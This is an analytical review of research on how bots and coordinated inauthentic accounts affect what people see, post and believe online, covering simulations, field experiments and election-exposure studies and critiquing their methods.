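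Suppose Ana and Ben agree on all five of their beliefs, and a bot persuades Ben to change one. They still agree on four, so when he tells Ana about the new belief he has an 80% chance of persuading her. If the bot changes four of his beliefs before he next talks to her, the chance falls to 20%. If it changes all five, Ben can no longer influence her, so the bot can't reach her through him.

The most active bots in the simulations influenced fewer people, even among their own contacts. Keijzer and Mäs explain that people tend to drop a new belief if their friends don't share it. Suppose a bot persuades Ben, who has a friend named Ana. She is as likely to talk to him as he is to talk to her, so she may talk him out of the belief, but if he has already persuaded her, she helps him keep it.

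Keijzer and Mäs's argument depends on people listening less to those who differ from them. Under DeGroot averaging, Ana keeps listening to Ben however far his opinion has moved, and giving more weight to a bot whose opinion is fixed at 1 can never reduce its long-run effect. Tarantino and colleagues found that careful placement of bots can backfire, which fits the argument, but their simulations also assume that people ignore distant views. A weak bot also takes longer to shift opinion, which matters if the campaign has to finish before an election.

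Another, simpler explanation may be that bots post content people would have shared anyway, in which case its rapid spread would be weak evidence of the bots' influence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how far the same content spreads without bots.

### Followers, appeal and volume

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, studied the spread of messages rather than changes in opinion. Their model, SimSoM, simulates a platform using a network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. Each message has a quality, such as accuracy, and an appeal. Users either post something new or repost a message from their feed, which holds a limited number of messages. They are more likely to repost a message if it is appealing, recent and already popular with the accounts they follow.

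Inauthentic accounts post only messages of zero quality, which their controllers can spread through infiltration, deception and flooding. Infiltration is measured as the probability that a real user follows any given inauthentic account. If a controller has 100 accounts, 10% infiltration means that the average user follows ten of them. Deception is measured as the probability that an inauthentic message has the highest possible appeal. Flooding multiplies the apparent engagement of inauthentic messages by up to 64.

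The last column below gives the average quality of messages in real users' feeds, as a percentage of what it would be without inauthentic accounts.

| Infiltration | Flooding | Deception | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | Below 50% |
| 1% | 64 times | None | Below 70% |
| 1% | None | Every message | About 70% |
| 1% | 64 times | Every message | Slightly below 70% |
| 10% | 64 times | None | 40% |
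| 10% | None | Every message | 40% |
| 10% | 64 times | Every message | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage. Its lead over the other tactics is probably larger than the table suggests, because the rows with 1% infiltration include any loss that this level of infiltration causes without flooding or deception. The other tactics also depend on infiltration, since nobody sees even an irresistible message if the account has no followers and no one reposts it.

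These percentages mostly reflect how much of the feed the inauthentic accounts have filled. If the average quality of real users' messages stays the same, 60% of the messages in a feed at 40% of its normal quality come from inauthentic accounts. The model does not include opinions, so it cannot show how much those messages would change what people think.

Real campaigns often fail to infiltrate networks of ordinary users. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta describes six networks that Twitter connected to China or Iran and removed for targeting the 2022 American midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. People can read a tweet without liking it, but the tweets would probably have received more likes if many ordinary users had followed the accounts.

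In SimSoM, bots did less harm by targeting influential users than by spreading the same effort across the network. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) explain why in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, using an earlier version of the model. Once an influential user's feed is full of bad messages, another one makes little difference, while many people with fewer followers have not yet been reached. On Eva's street, by contrast, a single well-chosen follower raised the average opinion far more than a badly chosen one, because that model has no feeds to fill up.

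SimSoM also estimates how many people see a message without reposting it, which outside researchers can rarely observe. In the simulation, about ten times as many people saw a message as reposted it. When reposts rose tenfold, the number of people who saw the message rose about sixfold for inauthentic accounts and nearly fourfold for real ones. If real feeds work like the simulated ones, repost counts may understate reach, and more so for inauthentic accounts than for ordinary users.

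Lou and colleagues compared their version of the model with Twitter data on articles from unreliable sources. In both, articles that bots tweeted more often also got more tweets from people, and the human tweets increased more than proportionally. But bots that simply picked up articles already popular with people could produce the same pattern, and the comparison relies on Botometer to tell bots from people. Matching the data is also a weak test because the model can make poor content either as popular as good content or more popular, depending on the settings.

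### Keeping a post out of sight

A controller can also influence Ana by keeping her from seeing something. Suppose a forum ranks comments by upvotes minus downvotes, and she reads only the top one. Ben's comment has a score of 10 and Cleo's has a score of 8. If three controlled accounts downvote Ben's comment, its score falls to 7, and Ana reads Cleo's without seeing Ben's or the accounts that voted it down.

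Mehta, State and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*, simulated Reddit to study how coordinated fake accounts affect recommendations. They chose Reddit partly because it has published descriptions of how it ranks posts, and they used millions of real posts to model how often users post, comment and vote. They ran the simulation with and without the coordinated accounts and compared the variety of posts in users' feeds and the share of views and engagement that went to misleading content.

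Their preliminary results cover brigading, in which members of one community vote down comments in another. They also planned to study puppet accounts that repeat a narrative. Brigading doesn't require fake accounts. If three real residents had disliked Ben's comment and voted it down, Ana's screen would have looked the same.

A documented ranking rule is an advantage over an invented one. However, the simulated users never join or leave communities, and the measures cover what they see and click on, not what they think.

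### Boosting what real people write

Votes from fake accounts can spread a genuine post as well as hide one. Suppose Ben writes an honest post about the noise the tram will make, and ten friends like it. For each like, the platform shows the post to ten more people, one in 20 of whom likes it. Each like therefore leads to half another like on average, and the post ends up with 20 likes and 200 viewers. If a controller adds 30 likes from fake accounts at the start, the post ends up with 80 likes and 800 viewers.

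Fifty of the 80 likes are genuine. If the platform later finds the fake accounts and deletes their likes, the post keeps those 50, which is 30 more than it would have had without the campaign. Nothing in the post's record shows that the campaign led to the extra 30.

This influence is hard to attribute. Suppose Ana is one of the extra 600 viewers, and the post lowers her support from 0.40 to 0.35. She would have stayed at 0.40 if either Ben had not written it or the controller had not boosted it, so Ben's peer influence on her is −0.05, and so is the controller's influence. The total is still −0.05, because the change needed both of them. A researcher who added the effects of native users to those of inauthentic accounts would count it twice.

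If Ana were told about the fake likes, she might discount the post's popularity and so avoid being misled by a false consensus. But she would have no reason to discount Ben's argument about noise, and if it persuaded her, she would probably stay at 0.35. Disclosure can correct her beliefs about other people's views without undoing the controller's choice of which views she saw.

In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 that posted in ways that could "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Many Americans object to new data centres because of their effect on electricity bills, and TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) was among the reports that described the accounts as amplifying existing concerns. In the published examples, the accounts raise these concerns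 in their own posts, some with AI-generated cartoons and some with links to genuine local news, rather than amplifying posts by people who already had the concerns.

Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, describes Darren Linvill's search for these posts. Linvill, who had earlier studied replies to Internet Research Agency accounts, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he concluded. His search may have missed accounts that didn't use the hashtag, and a post without engagement may still have had a few readers. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no figures for reach or engagement, so outsiders cannot check.

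The posts Linvill found are unlikely to explain American opposition to data centres. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, 12 percentage points more than in a February and March survey. Both surveys took place after the posts appeared.

At least two of the images in X's announcement had already appeared in OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026). OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT users, probably at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. One of the group's reports, about Facebook, recommended that accounts interact with one another to amplify messages while making the engagement look organic.

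In an earlier network, bots made posts from other fake accounts look more popular than they were. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) found 165 bots that mainly promoted ten other inauthentic accounts. Over a year, the bots reposted or quoted one of those ten accounts 1,938 times.

The group that OpenAI banned also tried something closer to boosting a genuine voice. Its members posed as Chinese immigrants, students and workers in the United States, and used ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber encouraging a former Chinese police officer to speak about the failures of American policy. If he had done so, he would have been expressing his own criticism at the request of an invented audience, and his viewers would have had no contact with the fake accounts. OpenAI does not report that the attempt worked.

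### What platform data could test

Nearly all the evidence for influence through feeds comes from simulations in which the modeller chose the ranking rule. If a simulated recommender gives every account's engagement equal weight, a bot can change what other users see. A real platform may ignore engagement from new or suspicious accounts, and it may rank posts by many things that bots cannot easily affect.

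*Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, reviews behavioural research and concludes that people are wrong to think algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to problematic content. This is another reason to doubt that feeds greatly multiply whatever a campaign puts into them, though it does not rule out the case of Ben's post, which is not problematic content.

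Researchers use simulations because experiments on real users are hard to run ethically. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) call studying such manipulation at scale in the real world "ethically and logistically impractical", and Lou and colleagues find it hard to imagine an ethical experiment that could validate their model. This is a strong objection to releasing fake accounts among real users, but platforms already have fake accounts and could learn a good deal by removing their effects.

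One way to measure a network's effect on ranking would be to replay old feeds. After removing the network, a platform could recalculate what it would have shown people if it had ignored the network's likes, reposts and clicks, including those its recommender had learned from. If only one post in 100,000 changes, the network can have had little direct effect on ranking, but if one in 50 changes, it may have mattered. The test doesn't change anyone's feed, but the platform must have kept records of what it showed people and how it ranked those posts.

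Replaying feeds would miss some of the effect, such as the 30 extra genuine likes on Ben's post. To count these likes, the platform would have to estimate which genuine likes came from people who saw the post because of the fake likes.

An experiment could capture these knock-on effects. The platform could stop counting engagement from suspicious accounts in some randomly chosen communities before doing so in others, and survey people in both groups about their opinions. It would have to assign whole communities, because if it changed only Ana's feed, Ben could still pass on to her what the fake accounts had pushed into his. Communities with few links between them would give the clearest comparison.

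Outside researchers cannot do either of these things with the data that platforms used to release. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of removed networks and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The six data sets from 2022 contained the posts of the removed accounts. To measure influence through feeds, researchers would also need to know what the platform showed to other users.

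## What people do after contact with a bot, compared with contact with a person

To find out whether a bot influences people differently from a person, researchers need three groups: people who have contact with a bot, people who have the same contact with an ordinary user, and people who have neither. Suppose they score the tone of Ana's posts from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). Her tone falls by 0.10 after an argument with a bot about the tram line. It would have fallen by 0.08 after the same argument with Ben, an ordinary user, and not at all without an argument. Only 0.02 of the drop is therefore due to her opponent being a bot. Researchers who compare her only with people who had no argument will report the full 0.10.

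### Changing who appears to be speaking

The Reddit experiment by Oda and colleagues came closest to including all three groups. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they picked 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 forums about advice and general knowledge, and randomly assigned them to nine conditions of 263 to 275 each. In eight conditions, the author received a short message and an award worth a dollar, either from an account that looked like an ordinary user's or from one that introduced itself as a bot. The message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. In the ninth condition, the control, nobody contacted the author.

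In a study by Oda and colleagues, recipients were more likely to write back to an apparent person than to a bot, whatever the message. The researchers had instead expected the bot to have more influence when it cited logic or a lottery, and the apparent person to have more when citing empathy or morals. Replies to the bot were so rare that the researchers could not compare its four messages.

Over the next 12 hours, none of the eight groups posted significantly more than the control group. People who had won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009).

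The lottery result may be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct their p-values for the number of comparisons, but reported them uncorrected because the results were so unexpected. They compared eight treated groups with the control group on nine outcome measures, which makes 72 comparisons, and chance alone would make three or four significant at the 5% level. They found four, three of which concern the bot's lottery. Even correcting for only the eight comparisons on a single measure would require the smallest p-value to be below about 0.006 (0.05 / 8). They also do not report a significant difference in activity between winners of the bot's lottery and winners of the lottery run by the account that appeared to be a person, which is the most direct comparison of the two accounts.

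The experiment is not strong evidence that bots and people have equal effects on activity either. Reddit users post in bursts, and Oda and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may have been too small to detect a weak effect. Among recipients who wrote back, those praised for their morals by the apparent person then posted more than the control group. But people who answer a stranger may have been about to post more anyway, and the control group was not limited to such people.

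The researchers ran both accounts, so the apparent person was also an inauthentic account. The experiment therefore compares a disguised account with a declared one. It shows that people are more willing to answer an account they think is a person, but not whether they would respond differently to a real person. The researchers also tested awards rather than arguments, and avoided political forums.

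In an earlier experiment, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Munger ran all the accounts by hand and sent the same message from each, varying only the account's apparent race and number of followers. The subjects were 242 white men who had tweeted a racist slur at another user. Munger sent most of them a rebuke reminding them that such language hurts real people. The account that sent it had the name and cartoon portrait of either a white man or a black man, and had either at most ten followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought. A control group of 51 men received no message.

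Only the white persona with over 500 followers had a significant effect. In the following week, the men it had rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. The difference was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months it was no longer significant. The other three personas had smaller effects, but each group contained only about 50 men, so the differences between personas could be due to chance.

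Rebukes from one persona may have increased use of the slur. Among the 84 men who showed their own name or face on Twitter, those rebuked by the black persona with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day than the control group in the first week.

Only three men accused the accounts of being bots, so the others who changed their behaviour apparently thought a real person had rebuked them. Munger did not have real white men with 500 followers send the same rebuke, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more effective. He also counted only the public use of one word, and the men may have stopped using it without changing their opinions.

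### One team behind many accounts

Students at the Technical University of Denmark built a network of 39 Twitter bots that passed for people at a glance. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that used these bots to study how people pass on new hashtags. The bots had about 25,000 followers in total, and many people followed several of them. Whenever someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. The bots then promoted eight hashtags the researchers had introduced, including one that encouraged flu vaccination and one that spread a rumour that the artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

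The researchers wanted to know whether people respond to the number of times they see a message or to the number of accounts it comes from. In their first model, simple contagion, each sighting has the same probability ρ of leading to a repost, so the probability of a repost after *k* sightings is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.

If ρ is 0.02, Ana has a 5.9% chance of reposting after three sightings, whether she saw three posts by one bot or one post by each of three bots. In the second model, complex contagion, her chance depends on how many different accounts she saw use the hashtag, and it rises most steeply around a threshold number of accounts.

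The team knew which posts the bots had sent to each follower but not which ones the follower had seen, so they fitted both models for a range of probabilities that a follower sees any given post. Complex contagion fitted better throughout the range.

If that is right, someone who controls several accounts can get more reposts by posting a message from all of them than by repeating it from one, and linear averaging does not capture this difference.

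However, the researchers controlled what the bots posted but let users choose how many bots to follow. People who follow eight strangers may also repost more readily. If so, reposts would rise with the number of bots a person follows even if each sighting of the message had the same effect. A test could avoid this problem by randomly assigning, for each person, how many of the bots they already follow send the message.

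Mønsted and colleagues also had no comparison group that saw the hashtags from independent people, and none that knew one team ran all the accounts. Their results are consistent with the idea that readers count one hidden source several times, but three real friends posting the same hashtag might have had just as much effect.

### People who choose to reply

Outside such experiments, people choose whether to engage with a bot, so researchers have to compare those who did with similar people who did not. In the Extinction Rebellion study, Li and colleagues compared 303 users who had replied to or quoted an account labelled as a bot with 184 users who had no such contact during the protests. They matched the two groups on ten measures from users' profiles, such as follower count and growth rate, then examined everyone's tweets for 30 days before and after the date of first contact.

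To estimate the effect of contact, they used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the contact group. Suppose the average tone falls from 0.10 to 0.02 among users who replied to a bot, and from 0.09 to 0.07 among the others. The estimate is then

(0.02 − 0.10) − (0.07 − 0.09) = −0.06.

Sentiment became more negative after contact with any kind of bot, most of all among people who had been neutral about the protests. Supporters' sentiment also fell, while opponents' did not change significantly. People tweeted more after contact with accounts that resembled political astroturfing bots and less after contact with other kinds of bot.

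Support for the movement did not change detectably. Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to estimate each person's position from their tweets before and after contact. Among those who had replied to a bot, 9% moved towards neutrality and 7% switched sides, compared with 10% and 6% in the comparison group. With groups of this size, a true difference of four or five percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

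A person's tweets can become more negative in tone while their support stays the same. The sentiment program scored the words in a tweet, not the position they expressed. A climate activist who starts calling government inaction a disgrace will get a lower score but may be more committed than before.

The study's comparison group had no contact with bots, and no group argued with hostile people instead. The estimate therefore includes both the effect of having an argument and any effect specific to bots. Someone who becomes gloomier after quarrelling with a bot about climate protests might have become just as gloomy after the same quarrel with a person.

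Even the effect of contact in general is uncertain, because people who reply to a bot may already be changing. Babutsidze and Vincileoni, in *Behavioral changes associated with interacting with bots on Twitter*, examined how the behaviour of about 54,000 people changed around the time they interacted with accounts that Twitter later removed as malicious. Koerner, Staicu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Bot Vulnerability from Posting Trajectories*, used data from this project to look more closely at the year before contact. They paired each person who had liked, replied to or mentioned one of 51 influential malicious accounts with someone from the same American state who had joined Twitter in the same year but had no contact with these accounts.

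Across the 9,586 pairs analysed, the people who would later interact with a malicious account posted more and more as the date of contact approached, while the others' activity stayed fairly stable. A researcher who compared only the weeks just before and after contact might attribute to the malicious account an increase that began before contact.

Li and colleagues checked whether their two groups were already following different trends before contact. Trends in the number of tweets were very similar (p = 0.967). The evidence was less reassuring for sentiment, the outcome that fell most consistently. Its p-value of 0.076 is just above the usual cut-off, and a test on a few hundred people can easily miss a modest difference in trends. They got similar results when they matched users in other ways, but no matching method can adjust for something the data do not record, such as a bad week that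 made someone both gloomier and more inclined to argue.

Li and colleagues estimate that about two encounters with a bot produce one additional tweet, and argue that such small effects add up to a profound one because bots post so much. But they estimated the effect only on people who had replied to a bot. Most people who see a bot's post don't reply, and the study did not measure how they react, so multiplying the estimate by the number of bot posts would go far beyond what the study supports.

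### Before and after contact, without a comparison group

Similar doubts apply to a study of tweets about the war in Gaza. Dey, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Coordinated Activity Modulates the Behavior and Emotions of Organic Users*, collected about 3.5 million tweets from September and October 2023 and searched for accounts that shared the same links, hashtags, text or reposts. They classed the 1,034 accounts most central to the network formed by this shared activity as coordinated and the rest as organic. Of 100 coordinated accounts they checked by hand, 62 were suspended or no longer existed. This suggests that many had broken Twitter's rules but does not show who ran them.

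The researchers measured how much organic users engaged with the coordinated accounts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of organic users' reposts that came from coordinated accounts | 10.51% |
| Share of organic users' replies that went to coordinated accounts | 10.62% |
| Share of all organic users' activity that involved coordinated accounts | 9.87% |
| Share of coordinated accounts' tweets that organic users reposted more than once | 36.58% |

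Dey and colleagues conclude that the coordinated accounts spread their messages through at least a tenth of the network. But the first three figures are shares of activity, not of people. Only about one organic user in 750 interacted with a coordinated account (1,766 did and 1,326,695 did not). To account for a tenth of all organic reposts, those 1,766 people must have reposted coordinated accounts more than 100 times each on average. Either they did repost that often, or the rates cover only part of the organic users' activity.

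In the week after their third interaction with a coordinated account, organic users had, on average, over 40% of their interactions with such accounts. Dey and colleagues suggest that this share rises with successive interactions because people may be attracted to the coordinated accounts' content. The average could also rise without anyone changing their habits. If Ben replies to a coordinated account once and Cleo replies to such accounts every day, both are included in the average after the first interaction, but only Cleo is included after the third.

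The researchers also used a language model to estimate the emotions in organic users' own tweets. Pessimism, sadness and fear became more common after interactions with coordinated accounts. Anger decreased in the three days after a third interaction and was higher after a week. With repeated interactions, some people's tweets became much angrier and others' much calmer.

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, in the middle of the study period, and tweet volume rose sharply. People who posted about Gaza would probably have sounded more frightened and sad as the war went on, whomever they talked to. Dey and colleagues compared people's emotions only with their own earlier ones, although the 1.3 million users who did not interact with the coordinated accounts could have provided a comparison.

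### Whether bots or people move first

If bots influence people, changes in what bots do should come before changes in what people do. Li and colleagues tested this in four bursts of discussion about Extinction Rebellion. Their statistical model predicts the next change in one series, such as the number of human tweets, from recent changes in that series and in another, such as the number of bot tweets. It also allows for a stable long-term relationship between the two. The table gives the coefficients, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 5% level.

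| Topic | Number of tweets, bots → people | Number of tweets, people → bots | Sentiment, bots → people | Sentiment, people → bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football game protests | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Disruptive engagement | 57.89* | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.34* |
| Protests against Extinction Rebellion | 3.37* | −0.38* | −0.08 | −0.65* |
| Politicised activism | 0.54* | 0.17* | 5.09* | 4.12* |

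In three of the four discussions, the number of bot tweets helped predict how many tweets people would post. In two of those three, this relationship was significantly stronger than the reverse. The sentiment of people's tweets predicted the sentiment of bots' tweets in three discussions, while the reverse was true in only one. The coefficients for volume range from 0.54 to 57.89, so their direction is more informative than their size.

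Li and colleagues conclude that bots drive the volume of heated discussions and react to people's sentiment. A bot that reacts this way can still be a stubborn agent, because its sentiment can follow people's while its position stays the same. For example, a program might be designed to answer angry posts with angry ones, always in favour of the same side.

People posting after bots does not prove that the bots influenced them, because both may be reacting to the same news. Li and colleagues adjusted for reposts of major news outlets, which should remove some of this effect, but news also reaches people through videos from the scene and messages from friends. The same pattern would also appear if some accounts labelled as bots belonged to very active people who are always among the first to comment.

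### Ties between protesters

Bots might also change whom people have contact with. In the Black Lives Matter study, Li and colleagues examined whether protesters who were surrounded by more bots at the peak of the 2020 protests later had less cohesive networks. They recorded who reposted whom on 7–8 June and 1–2 September, and used data from 1–2 May as a baseline.

They measured cohesion in two ways. For individual users, they calculated the share of pairs among a person's human contacts who were also linked to each other. If Ana has *k* contacts and *e* links among them, this clustering coefficient is

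2e / (k(k − 1)).

An account with four contacts and three links among them scores 6 / 12 = 0.5. If one of those links disappears by September, the score falls to 0.33. For whole communities, the measure was the share of all possible links between human members that existed.

The researchers measured an individual's exposure by counting the links between that person's contacts and accounts labelled as bots. They left out the person's own links to bots because those reflect the person's choices. They measured a community's exposure by dividing the number of links between its human members and bots by the number of such links that were possible.

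The analysis covered the networks of 3,291 individuals and 642 communities. The coefficients below show how the change in cohesion varied with exposure. A negative coefficient means that greater exposure went with a larger loss or a smaller gain in cohesion, and asterisks again mark significance at the 5% level.

| | Individuals | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | −0.282* | −0.871* |
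| Adjusted for baseline cohesion | −0.028 | −0.894* |
| Also adjusted for account characteristics | −0.040* | −0.705* |
| Additional effect of exposure among supporters | −0.216* | −0.439 |

For individuals, adjusting for baseline clustering removed 90% of the association, so most of it reflected how closely knit people's networks already were. The remaining association is small, although it survived a correction for overlap between the networks. The association for communities held up much better, but bot exposure and the other factors in the model together explained only about 7% of the variation in cohesion change.

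Li and colleagues report that the loss of cohesion was concentrated among supporters of the movement. The individual data fit this. In the model that separates the two groups, the coefficient for bot exposure is −0.062 for supporters (0.154 − 0.216) and +0.154 for everyone else, so greater exposure went with more cohesion afterwards among people who were neutral or opposed. If bots generally weakened ties between people, this group should have lost cohesion too.

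In the communities, the additional effect among supporters was not significant at any of the three thresholds the researchers used to label bots. For individuals, it was no longer significant (−0.038) when the researchers counted only later reposts about Black Lives Matter, which left 714 people. In that check, exposure was still associated with lost cohesion for both individuals and communities. The evidence that cohesion fell more where there were more accounts labelled as bots is therefore stronger than the evidence that the effect was largest among supporters.

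The bots may not have caused the loss of cohesion. Some groups probably formed only for the protests, reposted everything on the subject in June, including posts by one another and by many bots, and had moved on by September. Such groups would show high exposure and a large loss of cohesion even if the bots had no effect on them. Adjusting for the structure of their networks in May cannot fully correct for this, because the groups may not have existed then.

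Mislabelled accounts are another possible explanation. If some of the supposed bots were very active protesters, "exposure to bots" partly measures contact with people at the centre of the protest, and the networks labelled human leave out some of their most active members.

A link here also means only that one account reposted another during a two-day period, so two activists who became friends in June and now organise by phone would count as no longer linked.

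Li and colleagues suggest that bots weaken social ties rather than change opinions, and that what the bots post matters little. The study tested neither claim, since it did not estimate bots' effect on opinions or compare bots that posted different things. It also did not compare exposure to bots with exposure to people who post equally often. The researchers could do so with their existing data by counting links to equally active accounts labelled as human. If those links predicted the same loss of cohesion, busy accounts or busy discussions would explain the loss, rather than bots.

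### Which of the five differences the studies isolate

Of the five ways in which inauthentic accounts might differ from ordinary users, researchers have tested false identity best. Experiments by Munger and by Oda and colleagues randomly assigned people to different apparent speakers while keeping the real controller the same. Their results show that apparent identity affects whether people answer, and suggest that it can affect what they do. Neither experiment included a real person, so the results show how much a disguise helps a controller, but not whether someone who really was what the account claimed to be would have had the same influence.

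Mønsted and colleagues came closest to testing whether it matters that one group controls many accounts. Their team secretly ran all the accounts in the study, but they did not compare these with independently run accounts. Munger's use of bought followers was a small test of the effect of follower counts. The bought followers may have made the white persona more persuasive, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

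None of these studies compared accounts by whether they could change their position or whether they followed a plan. The observational studies of protests and the Gaza war cannot separate any of the five properties from the others. The accounts in them may have had all five or none, and researchers inferred what the accounts were from how they behaved.

An experiment that did include real people would have to be large, because the number of participants needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of that difference. If 250 people per group were enough to detect the fall of 0.10 in Ana's example, detecting the 0.02 difference between the bot and Ben would take 25 times as many, or 6,250 per group.

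## Exposure to influence campaigns and changes in attitudes and votes

To find out whether a campaign changed opinions or votes, researchers have to survey the same people before and after it and know which of its posts appeared in their feeds in between. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues did this for the 2016 American presidential election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and the end of October, and asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected all of the roughly 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and identified those from accounts Twitter later linked to foreign governments.

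### Who had Russian posts in their feeds

About 63% of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feed, which Eady and colleagues scale up to roughly 32 million Americans. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. By the study's totals, that 1% was about 15 people, who had some 470,000 Russian posts in their feeds, or around 140 a day each. In the last month of the campaign the average respondent had about 4 a day, while the median was zero in every week.

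The same feeds contained far more political material from domestic sources. In that last month, the average respondent's feed had 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Strong Democrats, whom the IRA might have hoped to turn against Hillary Clinton, did not have similarly high exposure. Few people had sought the posts out. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came through reposts, mostly by ordinary users.

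### Comparing each person with their earlier self

Eady and colleagues tested whether people with many Russian posts in their feeds had moved further on issues such as Donald Trump's border wall, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with few or none. They compared changes in opinion, by the same logic as difference-in-differences, because strong Republicans would have supported the wall with or without Russian posts. Comparing only the two groups' opinions in October would therefore be misleading.

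This method removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same throughout the campaign, but not the effect of things that change. If strong Republicans rallied to Trump's positions because of his speeches, the comparison would count some of that movement as an effect of the Russian posts. It could also miss a real effect, because someone who starts at 95 has only 5 points left to move.

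The researchers applied the method to eight policy issues and to left-right ideology. For each of the nine, they measured the respondent's own position and how far apart the respondent thought Trump and Clinton were. They measured exposure both as the number of Russian posts (on a logarithmic scale) and as whether the respondent had been exposed to any. Only two of the resulting 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated more polarisation.

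### Showing that an effect is small

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to find one. Equivalence testing can distinguish between these. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.2 standard deviations, and then tests the claim that the true effect is at least +0.2 and the claim that it is at most −0.2. If both can be rejected at the 5% level, the effect probably lies in between. In practice, the researcher checks whether the 90% confidence interval falls entirely between −0.2 and +0.2.

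Suppose two studies estimate an effect of 0.05. The larger study has a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.12, which rules out an effect of 0.2 in either direction. The smaller study has an interval from −0.15 to 0.25. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but only the larger study shows that the effect is small.

Eady and colleagues could reject effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 outcomes. If an outcome's standard deviation is 20 points on the 100-point scale, that rules out shifts of more than 4 points. Their estimated effects were around 0.05 standard deviations.

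For votes, they estimated that the Russian posts changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. For a wider measure, which also counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party, the estimate was −0.4 points. Both estimates are in the opposite direction from what the IRA wanted, but they are too close to zero for the direction to mean much.

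### Contact with troll accounts in late 2017

An earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), reached a similar result with a different measure of exposure. It used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter gave the researchers a non-public list of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could see who had come into contact with one. Contact meant liking or reposting an IRA account's tweet, following an IRA account, or having a friend who mentioned one.

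About 19% of the respondents had contact with an IRA account. The strongest predictor of contact was how one-sided a person's political network was, followed by interest in politics and frequent use of Twitter. Even for people who had contact, IRA accounts made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and reposts.

To estimate the effect, Bail and colleagues compared 44 people whose first contact came between the two surveys with 1,106 who had none. They looked at six outcomes:

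- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its supporters as colleagues, friends or in-laws
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten policy questions
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts leaned their way

None changed significantly. But with only 44 people in one group, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. An effect that large would be very large for a few tweets.

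Bail and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, using YouGov's records of people's self-described ideology from February 2016 to April 2018. This raised the number of people with contact to 213 and lowered the smallest effect the analysis could detect to about 0.21 standard deviations. They found no significant effect, even among the 67 people with three or more contacts.

Some people in the comparison group may also have seen Russian posts. Twitter had deleted reposts of IRA tweets, so Bail and colleagues could not tell who had seen one through a friend's repost. They argue that this matters little because mentions were more common than reposts, but in Eady and colleagues' data, people saw Russian posts mainly through reposts. If many of the 1,106 had seen such posts, the two groups were more alike than they seemed, and any effect would have been harder to find. Twitter had also begun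 suspending IRA accounts in early 2017, and the number active each day had fallen from about 300 to 100.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Neither study could show whether people had looked at the posts. Platforms have better records, and Meta shared some of them for the 2020 election. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 49 networks that Meta had removed. Of these, 13 were removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the other 36 used politics to make money. They counted a view on Facebook whenever a post was on someone's screen for more than a quarter of a second.

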